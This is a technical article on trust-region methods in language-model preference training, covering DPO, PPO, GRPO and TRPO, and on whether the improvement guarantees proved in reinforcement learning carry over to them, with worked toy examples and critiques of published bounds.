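# Trust-region constraints in preference optimisation: can each update be guaranteed to improve a language model?

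## Background: preference training, reward and distance between policies

Preference training adjusts a language model toward the answers people prefer. It usually follows pre-training, where the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus, and supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate good example answers. The training data are comparisons in which a person, or another model standing in for one, reads two answers to the same request and picks one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

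Preference training requires a choice about how far the model may move. Trust-region methods, which are well known in reinforcement learning, keep each updated model close to the previous one. They come with a proof that, under stated assumptions, no update makes performance worse. DPO has no such proof, but several newer variants of it use the trust-region idea, and some are claimed to have the same guarantee.

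### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. A language model fits this description. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, and it builds that probability one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it.

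A language model can be described in two ways. The first treats the whole response as a single action, so the model receives a prompt, picks one response from an enormous number of possibilities, and gets one score. The second treats the response as a sequence of choices. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action as the next token, drawn from a vocabulary that often exceeds 50,000 entries, and the trajectory as the response. DPO's derivation uses whole responses, while most reward-based methods work token by token.

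The two descriptions give the same probabilities, but a limit on how much each token's probability can change is much looser than the same limit on the whole response. If an update raises the probability of every token in a 100-token response by 1%, the probability of the whole response rises by a factor of $1.01^{100}\approx 2.7$.

### Two ways to measure distance

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and an update changes the model's probabilities for them from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). How far did the policy move?

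Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is $\tfrac12(0.1+0+0.1)=0.1$, so no set of responses has gained or lost more than 10 percentage points of probability.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the log of the probability ratio, with the average taken under the first of the two policies:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi'(y)}$$

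The divergence from new to old is $0.6\log 1.2+0.3\log 1+0.1\log 0.5\approx 0.040$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and from old to new it is about 0.047. The order of the arguments can matter a lot. If the update had removed C, giving (0.7, 0.3, 0), the divergence from new to old would be 0.236, but the divergence from old to new would be infinite, because the old policy sometimes produces C and the new one never does.

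By Pinsker's inequality, in the form that *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, the square of the total variation is at most half the KL divergence. For the first update, the squared total variation is 0.01 and half the KL divergence is 0.020. A cap on KL therefore also caps total variation, but a cap on total variation does not cap KL, as the missing response C shows.

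A language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so training code estimates the KL divergence between two models from responses sampled from the first. The divergence equals the sum of the models' per-token divergences, averaged over such responses. A common estimate at each token, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the sampled token.

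### From comparisons to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link between picks and scores. It assumes that each response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference of two rewards:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. The model also makes an assumption about people's preferences that may not hold. For example, no Bradley–Terry rewards can reproduce the choices of a group whose majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

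RLHF fits a reward model by maximum likelihood under this assumption and then looks for a policy that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is expected reward. The second penalises the policy by $\beta$ for each nat of KL divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the supervised fine-tuned model. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual reasons for this penalty: the reward model is a fitted estimate that is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and an unrestrained policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

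### The best policy in closed form

This objective has an exact solution. Fix one prompt, write the KL term out as a sum, and pull the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to 1. Call its sum $Z$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

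Substituting this back gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the maximum is $\beta\log Z$, reached at $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

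Back to A, B and C, with (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) as the reference policy. Let B earn a reward of 1 and the others 0, and set $\beta=1$. (These are made-up numbers, but they come in handy later.)

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Optimum $\pi^*$ | 0.330 | 0.538 | 0.132 | 0.538 | 0.122 | 0.416 |
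| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.204 | −0.204 |

Always answering B earns the most reward but scores worse on the objective than no training. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty for drift is small, so the optimal policy answers B more than 99.9% of the time.

The maximum runs over all possible distributions, so a particular neural network may not be able to represent $\pi^*$. In addition, $\pi^*$ only reweights what the reference policy already does, so a response with zero reference probability keeps zero probability whatever its reward. The theorem that Rafailov and colleagues use to justify rewriting rewards as policies therefore assumes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)>0$ everywhere, along with $\beta>0$.

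### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Knowing $\pi^*$ is not much direct help, since $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. DPO gets around this by running the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a statement about preferences that mentions no reward model. The last move replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the network in training, $\pi_\theta$, and fits it by maximum likelihood. Write $h_\theta(x,y)=\beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for the implicit reward, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ for the preferred and rejected responses. The DPO loss is

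$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The term $h_\theta(x,y)$ is positive if training has made response $y$ more likely than it was under the reference policy, and negative if training has made it less likely. The margin is $h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)$, the value for the preferred response minus the value for the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ converts the margin into a predicted chance that the annotator picks $y_w$, the negative logarithm penalises a low prediction, and the expectation averages over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

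At the start of training, $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so every margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.693$. Suppose the data contain one comparison, A over C, and the policy moves from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) with $\beta=0.1$, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used. The margin is $0.1\times\log(1.2/0.5)\approx 0.088$ and the predicted preference for A is 52%. The loss falls only to 0.650, even though the probability of C has halved. Reaching a margin of 1 at this $\beta$ takes a 22,000-fold change in the relative odds of the two responses, which is very large for three options but a moderate shift per token over a long answer.

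The gradient raises $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and lowers $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, with weight $\beta\,\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_l)-h_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$, so pairs in the wrong order pull hardest. (The derivation in the paper's appendix ends with the argument of $\sigma$ the wrong way round. The version in the main text is correct.)

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the data are rich enough and the optimiser finds the minimum, the policy that minimises the loss is $\pi^*$. The derivation does not cover the policies that training produces before reaching that minimum, and the loss does not include the model from just before the current update.

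### Drift from the reference and the size of one step

Reward-based methods use that earlier model, the previous policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The best known of these methods is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO samples a batch from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. It then makes several passes over the batch, multiplying each advantage by the probability ratio $\rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$. PPO clips $\rho$ to within, say, 20% of 1, which removes the incentive to push the ratio further from 1.

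Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps PPO's clipped ratio but drops the second network that PPO trains to predict rewards. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from that response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The GRPO objective in *DeepSeekMath* uses both distances. Clipping restrains how far $\pi_\theta$ moves from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and a separate penalty grows with its KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty guards against the reward model's errors throughout training. Clipping restrains each step because the batch was sampled from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and describes the new policy well only while the two policies are close. The algorithm refreshes $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for every new batch, but resets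 $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ only at the start of each much longer outer round.

Clipping and the reference penalty can each operate without the other. The main *DeepSeekMath* run made a single update per batch. At that update $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the same model, so every ratio is 1, clipping has no effect, and only the reference penalty was active. Some later GRPO experiments, in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), keep clipping but omit the reference penalty. *TROLL* (2025) replaces clipping with an explicit cap on the KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ at every token.

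Small updates can add up to a large drift. Suppose the policy starts again at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and each of five updates moves 0.05 of probability from A to B. Each update has a total variation of 0.05 and a KL divergence, new to old, of less than 0.007. The policy ends at (0.25, 0.55, 0.2), where its total variation from the start is 0.25 and its KL divergence is 0.160, more than twenty times that of any single update. A large update can also remove drift. If the next update returns the policy to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), no drift remains, although that update's total variation is five times that of each earlier one.

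The literature fairly often blurs the distinction between limiting a single update and limiting total drift from a reference policy. Srivastava and Aggarwal write that KL penalties keep the policy "within the trust region of the original supervised baseline", which uses the term for the first kind of limit to describe the second. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) defines a trust region as a penalty toward a "fixed reference policy", then gives $\pi_{\text{old}}$ as the typical reference. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) likewise describes $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as often set to $\pi_{\text{old}}$. A theorem about one distance carries over to the other only if the method resets its reference to the current policy before every update, which makes the two distances the same.

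### Where the training responses come from

Offline training uses a fixed set of responses. In the original DPO recipe, developers sample pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, collect labels and then train without sampling again. In practice they often reuse a public dataset whose responses came from some other model. For such datasets, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on the preferred responses and using the result as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to narrow the mismatch between $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the model that produced the responses.

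Online training draws new responses from the model as it changes. The online version of DPO in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) generates several responses per prompt at every step, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the highest-scoring response, as preferred, with the lowest-scoring, as rejected. Unlike the original DPO, this version needs a judge to score responses, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points to the resources required to use one throughout training.

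Iterative training lies between offline and online training. The model generates a batch of pairs, is trained on it, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) varies how often the model that generates responses is updated, copying the latest weights into it every $s$ steps. Training is fully online at $s=1$ and gets closer to offline as $s$ increases.

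*DeepSeekMath* compares sampling from the current model (online) with sampling from the initial model, using a method that fine-tunes on sampled answers that turned out to be correct. The two gave similar results early in training, but the online version did clearly better later. This would be expected if stale responses are a problem because the model gradually becomes less like the one that wrote them.

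Online methods train on fresh responses but can still take steps that are too large, while offline methods can take very small steps. The improvement proof from reinforcement learning relies on both fresh responses and small steps, because it uses the previous policy's own behaviour to estimate performance and then limits how far the next policy can move from the previous one.

### What "improvement" could mean

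In the table above, moving from the reference policy to "always B" more than triples expected reward but lowers $J$, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on which measure is used. Preference training adds more measures: the DPO loss on a fixed set of pairs, the score from a learned reward model, the unobservable reward behind people's choices, and the rate at which judges prefer the new model's answers. An update can improve some of these and worsen others.

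The word "update" is just as ambiguous, since it might mean one gradient step, one batch in PPO, one round of iterative DPO or a whole training run. A claim that a method improves a language model at every update therefore has little content unless it specifies which quantity improves, between which two policies, and under what assumptions about the preferences, the data and the step size.

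## The improvement guarantee in reinforcement learning and its conditions

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the algorithms of the time had any performance measure that was certain to improve at every step, and found shortcomings in both greedy and policy-gradient methods. Greedy methods estimate how good each state is and then take the action that looks best. If the estimates are wrong by up to $e$, performance can fall by as much as $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma=0.99$, that is 198 times the error. Policy-gradient methods move the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward, so a small enough step improves performance, but finding that direction from samples can take a very long time. In one of their examples, with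 50 states in a row, a policy that picks actions at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal.

Their remedy was to mix a little of the greedy policy into the old one, and they proved a lower bound on how much the mixture improves on the old policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the bound from mixtures to any pair of policies. Most later trust-region guarantees are based on that theorem.

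### The performance difference identity

Write $\eta(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. ($J$ still means the objective with the KL penalty.) The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the reward that $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ onward, $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity after taking action $a$ first, and the advantage is $A_\pi(s,a)=Q_\pi(s,a)-V_\pi(s)$. The identity relates a new policy $\pi$ to the old one:

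$$\eta(\pi)=\eta(\pi_{\text{old}})+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t A_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here, the new policy generates the states and actions, but the advantages are those of the old policy. The proof uses the fact that an advantage is the expected value of $r_t+\gamma V_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1})-V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$, so value terms from successive steps cancel in the sum. This leaves the new policy's total reward minus $V_{\text{old}}(s_0)$, and the average of $V_{\text{old}}(s_0)$ is $\eta(\pi_{\text{old}})$.

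Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the expected number of visits to state $s$, discounted in the same way. Grouping the sum by state gives

$$\eta(\pi)=\eta(\pi_{\text{old}})+\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,A_{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

If the new policy's average advantage is zero or more in every state, performance can't fall, however far the policy has moved. Neural networks rarely meet this condition, because estimation and approximation errors leave some states where the average advantage is negative. The outcome then depends on how often the new policy visits those states, and its state distribution $d_\pi$ is unknown until the policy is run.

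### A surrogate built from old data

Schulman and colleagues therefore replace the new policy's visits with the old policy's:

$$L(\pi)=\eta(\pi_{\text{old}})+\sum_s d_{\text{old}}(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,A_{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

This is the surrogate objective. Training code can estimate it from text the old policy has already produced, by weighting each sampled action's advantage by the probability ratio $\rho$, as PPO does.

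A toy example shows the effect of the replacement. A model writes two tokens, each X or Y, and earns a reward of 1 if exactly one of them is X. Its only parameter is the probability $p$ of writing X, which is the same at both positions. With no discounting, its expected reward is $2p(1-p)$, or 0.42 at $p=0.3$. An update then raises $p$ by $\delta$.

The gain at the first token is $0.4\delta$ whichever policy's visits are used. At the second token, writing X more often helps after a Y and hurts after an X. The old policy writes X first 30% of the time, so the surrogate gain at the second token is $0.7\delta-0.3\delta=0.4\delta$. The new policy writes X first with probability $0.3+\delta$, so the true gain there is $(0.7-\delta)\delta-(0.3+\delta)\delta=0.4\delta-2\delta^2$.

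| Increase in $p$ | Surrogate gain ($0.8\delta$) | True gain ($0.8\delta-2\delta^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.24 |

The close agreement for small steps holds in general. At $\pi=\pi_{\text{old}}$ the surrogate equals the true performance, because a policy's average advantage over itself is zero in every state. Their gradients are also equal there, because a change in how often states are visited affects performance only when multiplied by these average advantages.

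The surrogate's gain is first order in the step size and its error is second order, so halving the step halves the gain but quarters the error. If the gain is $gt$ for a step of size $t$ and the error is at most $ct^2$, any step shorter than $g/c$ improves performance. This works whenever the gradient isn't zero. A trust region can guarantee improvement only because the error shrinks faster than the gain, so smaller steps don't help a method whose error is also first order.

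### The lower bound and the proof

Knowing that a small enough step improves the policy is of limited use without a bound on the step size. Let $\alpha$ be the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies' action distributions in any state, and let $A_{\max}$ be the largest absolute advantage. The proof in the TRPO paper samples actions from both policies using shared random numbers, arranged so that in any given state the policies pick the same action with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

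Only disagreements between the policies can give the new one a non-zero average advantage, so in any state that average is at most $2\alpha A_{\max}$ in size. The two runs visit the same states until they first disagree, and the chance that they have disagreed before step $t$ is at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. The surrogate's error at step $t$ is therefore at most $4\alpha A_{\max}\big(1-(1-\alpha)^t\big)$. Adding this up over all steps, with discounting, gives

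$$\eta(\pi)\ \ge\ L(\pi)-\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

The $\alpha$ is squared because an error requires the two policies to disagree twice, first in a way that leads the new policy into a different state and then in the action it takes there.

By Pinsker's inequality, the bound also holds with KL:

$$\eta(\pi)\ \ge\ L(\pi)-C\max_s\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

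Total variation is symmetric, so the KL divergence may run in either direction, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out.

Call the right-hand side $M(\pi)$ and let $\pi_{\text{new}}$ be the policy that maximises it. At $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the KL term is zero and $L=\eta$, so $M(\pi_{\text{old}})=\eta(\pi_{\text{old}})$. Then

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ M(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ M(\pi_{\text{old}})=\eta(\pi_{\text{old}})$$

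The first inequality is the bound, and the second holds because the old policy was one of the candidates. The optimiser doesn't have to find the maximum, only a policy that scores at least as high on $M$ as the old one. Leaving the policy unchanged also satisfies the theorem, so monotonic improvement doesn't imply that training ever reaches a good policy.

The constant needs some care. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* gives the total-variation form with a 2 where the TRPO paper has a 4, and 2 is too small. Suppose the old policy flips a fair coin to go left or right, then flips another to pick an action worth +1 or −1, with $\gamma=0.1$. The new policy always goes left, where it always picks −1, although it would pick +1 on the right. Weighted by the old policy's visits, half left and half right, the surrogate shows no change. The true return falls from 0 to −0.1.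 Here $\alpha=0.5$ and $A_{\max}=1$, so the penalty is 0.123 with a 4, which covers the loss, and 0.062 with a 2, which doesn't. (The paper derives its own bound for language models separately, and that one does not depend on this constant.)

With the correct constant, the bound can certify only very small updates. At $\gamma=0.99$ the penalty is $39{,}600\,\alpha^2A_{\max}$. Even if the new policy had the largest possible average advantage in every state, the surrogate gain would be only $200\,\alpha A_{\max}$. The bound could then certify an update only if $\alpha$ were below about 0.005, which means moving no more than half a percentage point of probability in any state. Kakade and Langford's own guarantee is similarly limited. If the greedy policy's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits is $\mathbb{A}$, and both single rewards and the rescaled total lie between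 0 and $R$, the right mixture of the old and greedy policies gains at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8R$. Halving $\mathbb{A}$ therefore reduces the guaranteed gain per update to a quarter.

### When the whole response is one action

The error came entirely from states that the new policy visits more or less often than the old one did. If the whole response counts as a single action, the only state is the prompt, and nothing the model writes affects which prompt comes next. Weighting by the ratio of whole-response probabilities then gives the true performance exactly:

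$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\right]=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

The only requirement is that $\pi_{\text{old}}$ gives some probability to every response that $\pi$ might produce. This is the case $\gamma=0$ in the bound, where $C=0$. In the toy model, a step of 0.6 had a surrogate gain of +0.48 when each token had its own ratio, but multiplying the two ratios together gives the correct gain of −0.24.

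The KL-regularised objective $J$ behaves almost as well. A common shortcut folds the reference penalty into the reward and freezes it at the old policy, so that each response earns $r-\beta\log(\pi_{\text{old}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Since $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})=\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{old}})+\log(\pi_{\text{old}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the true objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[r-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\big]$$

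The error of the frozen surrogate is exactly $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the previous policy. This error is second order with a known constant, and subtracting it makes the surrogate exact again.

When the surrogate is exact, a trust region only has to limit sampling error, but that error can be severe. Suppose one response receives a reward of 1, all others receive 0, and the old policy produces the rewarded response 0.1% of the time. A candidate policy that always produces it has a true performance of 1. If that performance is estimated from batches of 100 samples from the old policy, about 90% of batches don't contain the rewarded response and give an estimate of 0. Most of the rest contain it once, with a probability ratio of 1,000, and give an estimate of 10. The estimates are correct on average, but the estimate from any single batch is too inaccurate to be useful.

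*Ordered Policy Optimization* (Cho and Xu, 2026) ties this sampling error to the tail of the ratio's distribution, meaning how often extreme ratios occur. If the tail is light enough for the weighted advantage to have a finite variance, the chance that an average over $n$ independent samples differs from the true mean by more than $u$ is at most that variance divided by $nu^2$. In the paper's control example, most ratios fall outside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, but the estimate stays reliable because very large ratios are rare. For language models, the ratio of a whole response becomes extreme quickly, which is one reason most reward-based methods go back to token-level ratios and accept the surrogate's error.

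### Six conditions for a guarantee

A method that promises improvement at every update has to supply everything the proof uses:

1. A defined performance measure, which is the same before and after the update.
2. A surrogate that equals this measure at $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and has the same gradient there.
3. A surrogate error that is second order in the step, with a known constant.
4. Data from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, or from a source with known probabilities that covers whatever the new policy may produce.
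5. A limit on the divergence from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ over the whole action distribution, including actions that nobody sampled, and tight enough for the constant in condition 3.
6. Accurate advantages.

The measure in condition 1 can differ from the task's own measure. Kakade and Langford prove improvement for the average reward from an exploratory set of starting states, chosen to include states that the task seldom reaches. They warn that the policy that scores best on that measure within a restricted class may perform poorly from the task's real starting states.

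The surrogate's gradient can easily stop matching the gradient of the average reward. For example, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives more weight to prompts where the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. If two equally common prompts have success rates of 50% and 2%, and the groups are large, their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.14. An update that lowers the first success rate by two percentage points and raises the second by one counts as an improvement after the division, although the average reward has fallen.

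*Rethinking the Trust Region* also contains a bound that can never certify an improvement. It subtracts a penalty of $4\xi\bar D$, where $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward and $\bar D$ is the total variation at each token, summed over the response and averaged over responses. This penalty is first order in the divergence, whereas another bound in the paper uses the squared maximum divergence. The surrogate gain is the average of the reward times $\sum_t(\rho_t-1)$, and the average of $|\rho_t-1|$ at a token is twice the total variation there, so the gain is at most $2\xi\bar D$. Subtracting the penalty leaves at most $-2\xi\bar D$. The inequality is true and limits how much an update can lose, but the old policy maximises its right-hand side.

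The data condition is just as easy to weaken without noticing. In *ExO-PPO*, Wang and Yang (2026) reuse text or actions from the last several policies and prove a bound on the new policy's advantage over the average of those policies. If the earlier policies scored 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, with 0.6 the current one, a new policy scoring 0.55 beats the average but is worse than the current policy. It therefore doesn't follow that maximising the bound guarantees improvement throughout training, although Wang and Yang suggest it could.

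Errors in the advantages do more damage than errors in how often states are visited, because taking smaller steps can't fix them. If every advantage estimate is off by up to $e$, the estimated change in a state's average advantage can be off by $2\alpha e$. This error shrinks in proportion to the step, but so does the gain. If the errors are large enough to reverse the gradient, every step makes the policy worse, however small it is. Schulman and colleagues state that their TRPO proof assumes exact advantages, and note that Kakade and Langford did account for this error. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) adds that approximation errors can corrupt updates even with unlimited data, and that no version of Kakade and Langford's method for function approximators, such as neural networks, yet keeps the per-step guarantee.

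### What TRPO gives up

TRPO, the algorithm that the 2015 paper recommends in practice, drops the theorem's penalty and maximises the surrogate subject to a cap on KL divergence, because the constant $C$ would make steps far too small. In the later PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues add that no single penalty coefficient works well across different problems, or even throughout one training run.

A fixed cap has a similar weakness, as the toy model shows. Near its optimum, at $p=0.49$, the gradient is small but positive. A cap of 0.01 nats, the value TRPO used in its experiments, allows a move to $p=0.56$. The surrogate rises by 0.0028, so the algorithm takes the whole step, but the true reward falls from 0.4998 to 0.4928. The penalised version would have moved $p$ by about 0.005. How tight a cap has to be depends on the size of the gradient, which shrinks during training. *Generalized Proximal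 Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound to a wide family of divergences and concludes that a "sufficiently small" cap guarantees improvement, but the toy model shows that no fixed cap stays sufficiently small.

TRPO also replaces the maximum KL divergence over states with an average. An average of 0.01 nats allows a divergence of 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand if the policy doesn't change on the others. The paper's evidence that this is harmless is a comparison on balancing a pole on a cart, the only problem where the maximum version was tractable, with a six-parameter linear policy. The maximum version learned somewhat more slowly but otherwise behaved similarly. The paper made no such comparison for simulated walking and hopping, where the policies had thousands of parameters.

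Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, worked out what an average does guarantee. They proved a bound in which the average total variation takes the place of the maximum, multiplied by the new policy's largest average advantage in any state. That factor shrinks along with the step, so the penalty is still second order, and maximising the bound does give monotonic improvement. With a cap $\delta_{\mathrm{KL}}$ on average KL divergence in place of the penalty, the result is weaker:

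$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})-\eta(\pi_{\text{old}})\ \ge\ -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta_{\mathrm{KL}}}\;\gamma\,\bar A}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\bar A$ is the size of that largest average advantage. The right-hand side is never positive, so the bound limits how much worse an update can make the policy but doesn't guarantee an improvement. At TRPO's settings, $\delta_{\mathrm{KL}}=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the limit is about $1{,}400\,\bar A$. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so once $\bar A$ passes about 0.07 the limit is larger than any possible drop. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) says that TRPO's average-KL constraint guarantees monotonic improvement, which is a stronger result than Achiam and colleagues proved.

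TRPO computes each step from a linear approximation of the surrogate and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence, then shrinks the step until the surrogate itself has improved and the KL divergence is within its cap. Schulman and colleagues report that without this check, an occasional large step caused a "catastrophic degradation of performance". With the check, performance tended to improve steadily in their experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, but the theorem doesn't cover the conditions of those experiments.

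### What PPO's clipping does

PPO has no explicit cap. For each sampled action it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\mathrm{clip}$ replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range, and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. If $A$ is positive, the gradient disappears once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$. If $A$ is negative, it disappears once $\rho$ falls below $1-\epsilon$. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning*, show that this amounts to pulling each ratio toward a target, $1+\epsilon$ for good actions and $1-\epsilon$ for bad ones, and applying no force at all beyond the target.

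Clipping removes a token's gradient but does not limit how far its probability ratio can move. All tokens share the same parameters, so updates for other tokens can push a clipped token's ratio further out of range, and nothing in the objective pulls it back. The first gradient step on each batch, which clipping does not affect, can overshoot the range by any amount. Wang and Yang cite earlier work in which clipping failed as the number of optimisation steps grew. *Mirror Learning* (2022) cites two other studies as showing that PPO fails to constrain the update, whether measured by KL divergence or by the ratios themselves. It also acknowledges that PPO has stabilised training on a wide variety of tasks.

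Clipping also acts only on sampled actions. Suppose three responses have probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and a batch of eight contains only the first two, which happens 43% of the time. An update to (0.55, 0.45, 0) gives ratios of 1.1 and 1.125, well inside the clipping range, but the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is infinite. Cho and Xu attribute to earlier work by Wang and others the general result that sampled ratios can all stay within the clipping range while the KL divergence grows without limit.

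Even for a sampled token, the ratio poorly measures how much probability has moved. The total variation distance between the old and new policies in a state is half the average of $|\rho-1|$ under the old policy, so PPO in effect checks one random sample of the quantity being averaged. *Rethinking the Trust Region* gives two examples. A token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.808, so it is not clipped at $\epsilon=0.2$ even though it has lost 19 percentage points. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, so clipping sets its gradient to zero even though it has gained less than one percentage point.

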